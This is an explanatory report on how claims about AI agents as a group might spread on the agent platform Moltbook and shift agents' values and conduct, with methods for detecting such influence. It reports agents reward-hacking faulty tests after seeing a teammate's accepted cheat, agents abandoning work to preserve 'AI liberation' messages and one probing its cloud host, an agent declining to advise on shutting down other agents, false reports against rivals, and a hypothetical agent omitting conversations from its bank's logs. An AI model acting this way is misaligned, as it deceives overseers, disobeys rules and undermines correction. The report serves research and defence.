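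Researchers could measure much of this with the existing method by replacing "cats" and "dogs" with "AI agents are tools" and "AI agents are a group with shared interests", then estimating β and *h* for the models that agents on Moltbook use. Repeating the test with each agent's own instructions and notes in the prompt would show how much these change the result. The estimates would indicate how large a minority could change which statement agents endorse when asked, but an agent may endorse a statement and go on working as before.

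## From shared claims to changed values and conduct

Suppose an agent that works for a bank has read many posts about the court order on chat logs and now calls itself "one of the watched". The bank asks it to install the logging that the court requires. The agent may install it promptly and in full. It may install it but, if asked, say that agents' privacy matters more than the customers' right to a record. Or it may quietly leave some conversations out of the logs.

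An agent's self-description, the values it expresses when questioned and its conduct can each change without the others changing. Value drift is a lasting change in the priorities an agent or population expresses or acts on, away from those its developers and operators gave it. A new self-description alone isn't value drift, and the bank's customers would suffer only if the agent's conduct changed.

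For a post about agents as a group to change conduct by way of identity, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The agent reads the claim.
2. It begins to describe itself in those terms.
3. It gives different answers about what matters.
4. It acts differently when a task sets the new priority against its instructions.
5. The change lasts into later sessions, or into later models.

Research on adoption and tipping concerns the first two steps. Most of the evidence on the later steps comes from experiments that involved no identity claims. An agent can also skip steps, for instance by copying another agent's behavior without changing its view of itself.

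### Answers that follow other agents' answers

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how much an agent's expressed values change when other agents' expressed values change. They took 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire, and used ten yes-or-no questions for each. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 10 for how strongly they endorsed the value.

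The agent being tested saw the responses of five other agents, some of which the researchers had prompted to take an extreme position. If x̄ is the average score of the responses it saw and y is its own score, then

y = βx̄ + c + ε,

where c is a constant and ε is the remaining variation. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.6 and the others' average rises from 5 to 8, the agent's own score rises by 1.8.

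Averaged over all 56 values, β was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. It varied more between values than between models. Agents running on a small Qwen model hardly moved on "true friendship" and "self-discipline", but followed the other agents closely on "detachment" and "preserving public image". Agents moved further when the five responses came from agents with different backgrounds, even though the average score was about the same. Five accounts that each word a claim differently may therefore have more influence than five that post near copies.

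To measure spread through a group, Liu and colleagues pushed one agent towards an extreme and compared the final agents' scores with those from an undisturbed run. They call the result system susceptibility:

SS = (1/|O|) × Σ |y<sub>pert</sub> − y<sub>base</sub>| / Δ.

O is the set of final agents, and Δ is the distance between the disturbed agent's usual score and the extreme. If that agent usually scores 5 and the researchers push it towards 10, Δ is 5. If the only final agent then scores 6 instead of 5, system susceptibility is 0.2.

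When each layer of agents reads the one before, a shift should shrink at every step to about β times its previous size. After three steps, 94 per cent of the shift would remain for a value with a β of 0.98, 21 per cent with a β of 0.59 and 2 per cent with a β of 0.28. This rough calculation fits what the researchers saw with three values at these levels. The most susceptible value stayed displaced over many rounds, and the least susceptible soon returned to normal.

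The agents could see other agents' responses when they answered, so a higher score may reflect agreement with those responses rather than a new priority. Liu and colleagues say they measure only expressed values. They also tested a setup closer to ordinary work, a writing team made up of a planner, a drafter and a reviser. When only the planner received an instruction promoting a value, the effect barely weakened by the end of the chain, losing at most 0.11 points on the rating scale. But a drafter that follows a slanted plan will produce slanted text whether or not it has adopted the value.

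### Stable agents in a distorted population

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) followed agents through repeated conversations. They based 1,238 personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey and gave each a position on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Pairs of agents discussed subjects such as the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations and kept a summary of every one. A language model then judged which values each agent had expressed.

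| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted later | In the "traditional and survival" group at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

The first two columns of percentages use the researchers' strict measure, which requires an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned side. Few agents drifted, but the population ended up far from where it should have been. The researchers had placed only 10.3 per cent of personas in the "traditional and survival" group. They had given 19.8 per cent moderate positions on both scales, and by the end that share had fallen to between 6.6 and 13.0 per cent.

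Both results can be true because they are measured from different starting points. Atif and colleagues measured drift against each agent's first two conversations, but measured the population's distortion against the assigned profiles. If 50 out of 100 agents with moderate assigned values sound traditional from their first conversation, and two others change later, only 2 per cent have drifted, but 52 per cent don't match their assigned values. Many of the errors in the study also ran in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out across the population.

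The drift figures are probably too low, because the researchers compared the first two conversations with the agent's whole history, which includes those two, and counted any change during them as a failure at the start rather than as drift. The judging was also imprecise, with agreement of 0.41 between the judge and human annotators on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate.

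The instructions explain part of the early failure. Personas with a persuasive speaking style were much more likely to miss their assigned values, with an odds ratio of 5.04 for GPT-4o. In a smaller test with 82 personas, leaving out age, religion and other personal details raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44 to 71 per cent.

If Moltbook's agents behave in the same way, many of them could share an outlook that came from the underlying model rather than from an operator or another agent.

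### Trait scores after competitive games

In some models, expressed values shift after contact with a ruthless agent. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt. In each round, the agents exchanged short messages and then decided whether to cooperate with each opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one agent defects against a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

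The researchers followed a "default" agent, whose prompt described it as a competitive game player and included little else. In some games, all three players had this prompt. In others, the default agent faced one opponent instructed to value honesty and cooperation and another instructed to win by any means, including lies. Before and after each game, the default agent answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. The table shows the change in its Machiavellianism score, in percentage points.

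| Model | Three default players | Mixed players | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Competition among identical players was enough to raise DeepSeek's score. For Llama, the opponents mattered far more, since its 6-point rise was not statistically significant but its 36-point rise was. This is the study's best evidence for what Chang and colleagues call misalignment contagion, the spread of harmful tendencies from one model to another through interaction. But it isn't a general rule, since Qwen became less Machiavellian and gpt-oss-120b mostly became more willing to cooperate.

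Chang and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt before every turn often made such drift worse, even though operators might expect it to help because models pay less attention to the prompt as a conversation grows. Their explanation is that a prompt covers only part of how a model behaves. Their prompt told the agent to compete and did not mention the kindness it showed without instructions, so repeating the prompt strengthened only the competitive behavior.

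The researchers therefore identified, before each game, the traits for which the model agreed with more than 85 per cent of the questionnaire's statements. Before each turn, they added one or more of these statements, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect," to the repeated prompt. This worked better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 combinations of model and trait. However, the added statements came from the same questionnaires used to measure the result. An agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably say so when asked, so the method may protect questionnaire scores more than conduct.

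In this experiment, the questionnaire measured the games' effect on the agents. The researchers don't report whether agents with higher Machiavellianism scores went on to defect more often.

### How cheating spreads among coding agents

The strongest evidence about conduct comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments and registered the predictions and analysis for each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round.

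Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

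These were live teams, so some of the gap could arise because certain problems were easier to cheat on. Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the records. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

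An agent that finds a cheat in the record can take it as permission to cheat, and can also copy a method that works. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the label stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters, but most agents copied without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

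The cheater's advocacy did not add to the effect of its example. When it recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it stayed silent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. In the networks where honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds.

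One agent in 256 is about 0.4 per cent, far below most of the thresholds for changing a convention. But the coding agents had a reason to switch that players of the naming game lack, because they could pass all the tests only by cheating. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The comparison between 44 and 2 per cent is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because Vaid planted only one cheater and did not otherwise control which agents had cheating neighbours.

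These agents broke a written rule because they saw in the record that a teammate had done so. They didn't need to believe anything about AI agents as a group.

### Whether a group identity changes conduct

No published experiment directly tests whether an agent acts differently because it has come to see itself as part of a group of AI agents. The closest experiments put agents into arbitrary groups and ask them to divide points.

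In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups. Each agent split points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and agents tended to favour their own. This bias vanished when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of fairness to people that holds the bias back. If so, framing that sets "we agents" against humans would have to overcome this norm before it could change how agents treat people.

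The agents in that experiment had nothing to lose, and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how much this matters. Chen placed agents in groups with names such as Blue and Gold, had them share points for ten rounds and then tested each agent alone. Chen measured favouritism as the points, out of ten, that an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to an outsider. When agents gave up nothing by giving points away, a group label alone produced a median favouritism of about 6 points in the 12 models that responded to labels. When agents could keep the points for themselves, the median fell to about 2.

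The behaviour agents had seen in their own group mattered more. When giving left the giver with less, seeing the history of the ten rounds raised favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. If everyone in the invented history had shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. If the agent's own group had favoured the other group, the agent did too, in all 15 models. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed, and used the label only to decide which strangers to treat that way.

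This suggests that posts saying "we agents must stand together" would change conduct less than visible cases of agents doing favours for one another. Some recent models may not favour their own group at all. In live games, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 split the points evenly almost every time, though both favoured their own group after reading an invented history in which everyone did. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favoured its own group even after reading that history.

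Chen also found that agents' stated loyalty poorly predicted their conduct. When another group excluded and robbed their team, no GPT-4.1 agents said they would leave for a neutral team, but all of them gave up three of their ten points to do so when they had the chance. After a member of their own group cheated, agents from every model reported less pride in the group, but nearly all the models treated the group's other members as before.

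Blue and Gold are also very different identities from "AI agents". In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, messages about the liberation and dominance of AI systems spread through teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents. The agents stopped their coding work and wrote files intended to preserve the message, and in one of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud service that hosted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted these messages, but a gentler message about the welfare of AI systems spread among Haiku agents. One of them reported changing the code to record when an AI process ends, "to mark that they existed".

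Here claims about AI and changed conduct appeared together, but the messages also contained orders. An agent that reads "the network is sovereign" along with a list of orders may follow the orders without adopting the identity.

To test whether imitation or identity explains the change, researchers could give copies of one agent different posts or reports to read. Some would get posts that make identity claims but no demands, some posts of equal length on another subject, and some reports of agents cutting corners on logging, with no identity claims. Each copy would then describe itself, answer questions about its values and install a logging system. If only the reports changed how well the copies installed the system, imitation would be enough to explain the result. The case for identity would be stronger if the identity claims alone changed how well they installed it, and mainly in the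 copies that had begun to describe themselves differently.

### Drift that outlasts a session

Most of these experiments end while the influence is still in the agent's context. Vaid tested what happens afterwards by giving agents a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The rates were then 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

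Papadopoulos and colleagues found a more persistent effect. They cleared each agent's context between sessions, so an idea could survive only in files. In one test, an agent saved a message about AI welfare and then read its files in a new session. When a user asked it for tips on shutting down some outdated agents, it replied, "I'm not the right mind to advise you on this." An idea about what AI systems deserve had outlasted the conversation where the agent encountered it and affected how the agent responded to a later request.

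The results probably differ because of what the agents wrote down and where. The messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested urged agents to save them, whereas Vaid's agents had no such encouragement. In tests with messages that asked for a specific action, agents that had saved the message in their persona file, SOUL.md, passed it on in 55 per cent of attempts. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17 per cent, and when they failed, it was mostly because they never brought it up.

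Agents also changed ideas as they passed them on, rewording them and often merging them with the default instructions to be helpful. In one message about AI welfare, they replaced a position on the rights of AI systems with a vaguer promise to treat other minds as real. A frame that spreads widely may therefore lose the part that would have changed conduct. Messages alone also failed to spread on the researchers' private copy of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the messages.

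Claims could last longer if developers trained new models on what agents write. Chang and colleagues cite research in which a "student" model acquired traits from a "teacher" model's output, even though that output did not refer to the traits. Agents' posts could plausibly pass on traits in the same way, but nobody has shown that posts from an agent platform have changed a later model's values. Vaid lists as an open problem the lasting effects of an accepted cheat in shared memory or training data.

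### Sanctions and desirable norms

Good conduct can spread by the same routes. Chen's agents copied fairness as readily as favouritism. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to self-spreading messages, and some agents with the warning persuaded others to delete what they had saved. When Vaid had an honest agent warn its team about the faulty test, the number that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning, and 2 when there were two.

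A colleague's warning was less effective once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

A group's disapproval can also restore cooperation. In one of Chen's tests, two members of an agent's group mistreated it for five rounds. The agent's identification with the group recovered more after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the two members than after an apology or the return of the stolen points. GPT-5.6 Terra later favoured the group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nobody did anything.

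A platform could add formal penalties. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which agents compete: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents were likely to follow the rules and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt produced the second half either with prompts or by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to reporting. Agents could report one another, and in the simplest system any report led to removal.

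In the marketing and chatbot settings, agents trained on the bad data soon filed false reports against rivals, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, most of their reports were accurate, because overfishing by others left less for them and so gave them a reason to report it. A committed minority on a platform like Moltbook could likewise use false reports to remove agents that reject its claims.

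Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable system gives each agent a reputation,

R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a checking model has confirmed, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets the weight of a false report. Each false report costs more than the one before. An agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, an agent with three confirmed and three rejected reports has a reputation of 5/24, or 0.21. It would have 0.56 if every report counted equally. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 2/3, so one newcomer can trigger a check, but it would take four agents with this mixed record.

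The researchers scored each system on how many bad agents it removed for each good one it lost, with 1 meaning no better than random removal. Against the trained bad agents, the reputation system scored 2.76 in marketing, 2.39 among chatbots and 4.47 in fishing, compared with 1.33, 1.10 and 3.14 for the simplest system. The reputation system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

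These scores measure which agents the system removes, not whether any agent behaves better. Like sorting, removal makes a population more law-abiding by changing its membership, and the remaining agents may have the same values as before. The platform also writes the rule that the checking model applies. If that rule forbade agents to help log one another's conversations, the same system would remove the agents that obeyed the court.

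## How to detect that a few agents are shaping the rest

Suppose that "we agents are watched" becomes a common sentence on a platform within a week, and that one busy account wrote it first. That account may have changed how other agents describe themselves. But the others may simply have read about the same court ruling, or run on the same language model, or held this view before the account existed. An investigator who wants to know which of these happened would take six steps:

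1. Code the claims, so that everyone counts the same thing.
2. Compare each account's share of the claims with its share of all posts.
3. Look for accounts that one person controls or directs.
4. Establish which agents saw the claims, and when.
5. Compare agents that saw the claims with similar agents that did not.
6. Check whether the agents that changed their descriptions later changed their conduct.

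The studies of Moltbook each cover only some of these steps, and outsiders can't properly complete the one about who saw what.

### Authors and linked accounts

The strong-claim rubric is a starting point for coding the posts, but the two models that applied it often disagreed, so people should label a sample too. The investigator can then divide each account's share of the claims by its share of all posts, which separates accounts that make the claim unusually often from those that just post a lot. An account with 2 per cent of the posts and 20 per cent of the claims makes the claim ten times as often per post as the platform average.

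Attention should be measured separately from posting, because the accounts that post most aren't always the ones that others respond to. For Moltbook's first twelve days, *Let There Be Claws* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posts and 0.99 for upvotes. The upvote figure may be too high because of the early flaw in the voting system. Reply counts are also incomplete, especially for the most popular posts, because the public interface returned at most 100 comments per post.

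Irregular timing can't prove that a person directs an account, but several accounts that repeatedly act together may have the same owner. *MoltGraph* defines a coordination episode as a set number of agents acting on the same post within a few minutes of one another, soon after the post appears. Posts with such episodes drew about 506 per cent more interaction in their first five days than similar posts without them, and appeared about 243 per cent more often in recorded copies of the feed.

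These differences don't show how much coordination achieves. A post can't have an episode unless several agents respond to it, so part of the extra interaction comes from the definition. A prominent place in the feed could also bring many agents to a post at once. Although 98 per cent of episodes lasted less than a day, ordinary posts on Moltbook also get nearly all their attention within a day. The researchers had no confirmed cases of coordination to check the method against, so an episode is only a lead for outsiders to follow up.

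### Who saw the claims

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* predicted which forums agents would visit next, but not which posts they would respond to, because the researchers had no way to log what each agent had seen. *MoltGraph* offers a partial substitute for such logs. Its crawler saved copies of the feed at intervals, which show that a post was visible at certain times but not which agents loaded it.

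A post may also have been visible only between two copies. Some agents that the investigator counts as unexposed will then have read the claim, so comparing the two groups will understate any real effect.

### Why influence and similarity look the same

Even a perfect record of who read what would not be enough to show that some agents are shaping others. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may be following Joey's example, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case.

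Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, is one source of sorting. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observers generally can't separate homophily from influence when the similarity depends on traits they can't see. Their argument also applies to agents. Suppose agent A follows agent B and each has a private file of instructions. B's post yesterday is evidence of what B's file contains. Since agents with similar files tend to follow one another, the post is also evidence of what A's file contains, so it helps predict what A will write today even if A never reads it. Controlling for A's earlier posts doesn't solve the problem, because they reveal only part of A's file.

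One-way ties can suggest influence where there is none. If A follows B but B doesn't follow A, influence should run only from B to A, so some researchers hoped to detect it by checking whether B's past behaviour predicts A's better than A's predicts B's. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, and this asymmetry still appeared in about 77 per cent of them. Most commenting on Moltbook runs one way, so this matters for any attempt to infer influence from who comments on whom.

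Even given this proof, researchers can measure influence if they can record the hidden traits that determine either what agents write or whom they follow. Shalizi and Thomas call a full record of such traits utopian for people. It is more realistic for agents, because much of what makes an agent distinctive is in text files that its operator can read and copy.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a shared environment as a nearly universal source of error in studies of social networks, alongside homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. AI agents share an environment in an unusual way, since thousands of them may run on the same model. If the developer updates that model, they may all start writing differently at the same time without any contact. An investigator can deal with this by comparing only agents that run on the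 same version.

Shared news is harder to rule out as a cause of apparent influence. When agents across a platform react to the same court ruling, those that post first will seem to lead the rest. Li, Li and Zhou guarded against this by comparing the posts that agents had commented on with random posts from the same day.

### Watching the whole feed

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) measured the feed instead of individual agents. A monitor sampled Moltbook about every six hours in April and May, taking up to 250 posts from each of three age groups: under 2 hours old, 3 to 8 hours old and 12 to 24 hours old. It converted the title and first 300 characters of each post into an embedding, then measured how similar the posts were, how far their average embedding had moved since the last sample and how far apart the age groups were.

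Neighbouring samples used more similar words than samples that Kopteva paired at random. The average content of each age group also persisted briefly. After Kopteva removed broad trends, its similarity was 0.26 to 0.32 between one sample and the next, but only 0.07 to 0.09 between samples three to four days apart.

Agents may have been influenced by older posts and picked up subjects from them, or they may just as well have been responding to the same outside events. Kopteva concludes that the measurements can't distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing them would require a separate record of events, links between earlier and later posts, and the identity of each post's author.

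Kopteva also found patterns that failed further checks. One ordering of the distances between age groups was the most common in April, at 24 per cent of samples, but in May it occurred in 10 per cent, less than the 17 per cent expected by chance. The similarity of posts also appeared to follow a cycle, but the cycle disappeared when Kopteva removed the long-term trend in a different way. Anyone who searches a feed for signs of a spreading frame will find some patterns like these, so the investigator should choose the phrase and the measure first, then test them on later posts.

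### Change that happens without a campaign

Opinions in a population of agents can shift even when nobody is trying to change them. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, measured this in groups of 30 agents. Every round, each agent read the opinions of about four others and rewrote its own. Two campaign agents, with 250 messages each, argued for and against a claim during the first 25 rounds, followed by eight rounds without messages. A separate model scored every opinion from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance).

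For each campaign, Nasim and Fay also ran the same network, with the same personas and starting opinions, without any campaign. They defined the campaign's effect as

A = x̄<sub>campaign</sub> − x̄<sub>no campaign</sub>,

where x̄ is the average opinion at the same round in each run.

Without a campaign, average support for the false claim that MMR vaccination causes autism fell by 0.15, and support for the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality rose by 0.15. When both sides campaigned about MMR, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change, so attributing all of the change to the campaigns would have overstated their effect by about two thirds.

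Opinions also became more alike on all eight topics without any campaign, with variance falling by 29 to 45 per cent, so growing agreement on a platform is not a sign that somebody is organising it.

Nasim and Fay also found that, on MMR, 97 per cent of the messages from the campaign agent assigned to support the claim argued against it. An agent whose operator tells it to promote "we agents suffer" might likewise post disclaimers instead. An investigator therefore has to read an account's posts before treating it as a source of the claim.

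These populations were small and all ran on one model, so the size of the drift may not carry over to Moltbook. An investigator also cannot rerun Moltbook without the suspected accounts, and has to use agents that did not see the claim as the comparison instead.

### A test for identity claims

Nobody has yet run such a comparison for claims about what agents are, but one could start with a distinctive phrase. Suppose one account starts calling agents "the logged class", a phrase that was almost unknown on the platform and that the same models rarely use elsewhere. An agent that later uses it probably got it from that account, directly or through others. Coders would still have to check whether the agent agrees with the phrase or is mocking it.

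The investigator also picks a placebo phrase that is equally rare and about the same subject but never appears in the account's posts, such as one from the court's press release. If the account's readers use this phrase more than other agents do, they were probably already more interested in the ruling.

In an invented example, 1,000 agents load the account's posts in the first week and 4,000 do not. In the second week, the investigator counts the agents that describe agents as a group that is being watched, in any wording. The investigator also groups the agents by whether they had made identity claims before.

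| Earlier identity claims | Exposed agents | Made the new claim | Unexposed agents | Made the new claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 600 | 108 (18%) | 400 | 56 (14%) |
| No | 400 | 12 (3%) | 3,600 | 24 (0.7%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 4,000 | 80 (2%) |

At first sight, exposure raises the rate from 2 to 12 per cent, or by 10 percentage points. But 60 per cent of the exposed agents had made identity claims before, compared with 10 per cent of the others. If the unexposed agents had the same mix as the exposed ones, their rate would be

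0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 0.7% ≈ 8.7%.

The difference shrinks to 3.3 points (95 per cent interval roughly 0.5 to 6.2), so two thirds of the apparent effect came from differences in who read the account.

Matching can miss other differences, and Egami (2018), in *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity*, offers a way to detect them. If the exposed agents already made the claim more often than their matches before the account's first post, something other than the account's posts must explain that gap. If the gap was 1.3 points, Egami's method subtracts it from the later gap, which leaves 2.0 points. This is right only if the hidden causes have the same effect before and after that post. With so few agents, 2.0 points would probably be indistinguishable from zero.

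Egami applied the method to attacks on refugees in Germany, which had seemed to spread from one county to its neighbours. After the correction, Egami found that they spread only to areas with a high proportion of school dropouts.

Estimates of influence depend heavily on what is matched. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, tested this against an experiment in which Facebook randomly withheld some posts from users' feeds. A simple comparison of users who had and hadn't seen a friend share a link overstated the effect of seeing it by 320 per cent. Adjusting for characteristics such as age barely helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 per cent of the error, and adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97 per cent.

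Matching agents on their past posts is therefore likely to work better than matching them on their public profiles, which also added nothing to predictions of which forums they would visit. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that their result may not hold for rare or new behaviour, and a newly coined claim about agents is both rare and new.

A platform could avoid most of these difficulties by randomising its own feed, as Facebook did. It would sometimes withhold one of the account's posts from an agent about to receive it, and record that it had done so. Every agent in both groups would then have been due to receive the post, and only chance would decide which ones did.

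To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent, such an experiment would need about 3,800 agents in each group. Cha and Kim found only 3,479 authors on Moltbook in fifteen days, so the company would have to combine results from many claims and accounts. Agents in the group without the posts might also meet the claim in other agents' replies, which would hide part of the effect. To find out whether a whole population tips, the company would have to randomise entire submolts.

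### What coding errors do to the result

So far the example assumes perfect coding. Suppose instead that the coding model recognises 70 per cent of the agents that made the claim and wrongly marks 5 per cent of those that did not. Among exposed agents, the measured rate is then

0.70 × 12% + 0.05 × 88% = 12.8%.

The matched rate for unexposed agents rises from 8.7 to 10.6 per cent, and the difference falls from 3.3 to 2.2 points. Errors that are equally common in both groups multiply the true difference by a factor equal to the share of real cases the coder catches minus the share of other cases it marks by mistake. Here that factor is 0.65.

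Error rates that differ between the groups can also exaggerate an effect. Exposed agents may write more about the court ruling, and the coder may mistake ordinary complaints about the ruling for claims about agents. If the coder wrongly marks 9 per cent of exposed agents but still 5 per cent of the others, the measured difference is 5.7 points, well above the true 3.3.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) found that communication researchers largely ignore classifier errors, although even highly accurate classifiers can distort later statistics. Researchers can correct for these errors with a human-labelled sample. For this test, the sample should include enough exposed and unexposed agents to estimate error rates for each group.

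### What researchers, platforms and operators can see

| Evidence | Outside researcher | Platform | Operator, for its own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and comments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts that each agent received | Only copies of the feed | Yes, if it keeps a log | Yes, if it keeps a log |
| Signs of a common owner | Timing and wording | Also logins and network addresses | Knows its own accounts |
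| Model, instructions and notes | No | No | Yes |
| Work outside the platform | No | No | Yes |

Outside researchers can find and report unusual concentration among a few agents, but they can seldom establish its effects. The platform can track and randomise which posts agents see, but it can't tell whether an agent saved a claim or later acted on it. An operator can see which post an agent read, what note it then wrote and what task it did afterwards, but only for its own agents.

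An operator with many agents can also run an experiment without the platform's help. A bank with 400 similar agents, for example, could let a random half read Moltbook and block the rest. Every week it would give both halves the same test tasks, including installing a logging system. A new version of the model would affect both halves alike, so a difference between their results would suggest that Moltbook was the cause. The bank would have to stop the halves from sharing notes, or claims from Moltbook could reach the agents that don't read it.

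*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation has fewer of the controls in the second kind of system than in the first, and fewer still in the third. The bank can stop its own agents from reading Moltbook, but only the company that runs Moltbook can remove an account there.

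### When to intervene, and how

A high share of the claims should lead only to closer monitoring, partly because of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of accounts would flag about 35 of those 3,479 authors even if none were manipulating anyone.

If login records confirm that one owner's forty accounts have been posing as independent agents, the platform can act without first proving that the accounts influenced anyone, because they mislead readers about how many agents agree. It could label the accounts and limit their combined share of any agent's feed.

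If accounts disclose who runs them, a platform should have evidence of an effect, preferably from a randomised feed, before it restricts them. It could then show their posts less often and watch whether the claim becomes less common among other agents. The claim may persist, since in Nasim and Fay's experiment the campaigns' effects did not fade during the eight rounds after the messages stopped.

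Only operators can deal with claims that agents have saved in their notes. An operator that keeps dated copies of its agents' files can search for lines that appeared after a visit to the platform and compare how the agent does a task with and without those lines. If a line makes the agent's work worse, the operator can delete it. Restoring the whole file from an earlier date is quicker, but it erases useful things the agent has learned since. Either way, the agent may save the claim again when it next reads the feed, so the operator should block the source or stop the agent from saving material from it.

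The bank should respond fastest to a change in conduct. If an agent starts leaving conversations out of the bank's logs, the bank should immediately remove the agent's access to the logging system and look for the cause afterwards. A note that only records that the company logs its agents' conversations is true, so the bank would have no reason to delete it unless the agent began to treat it as grounds for disobeying.
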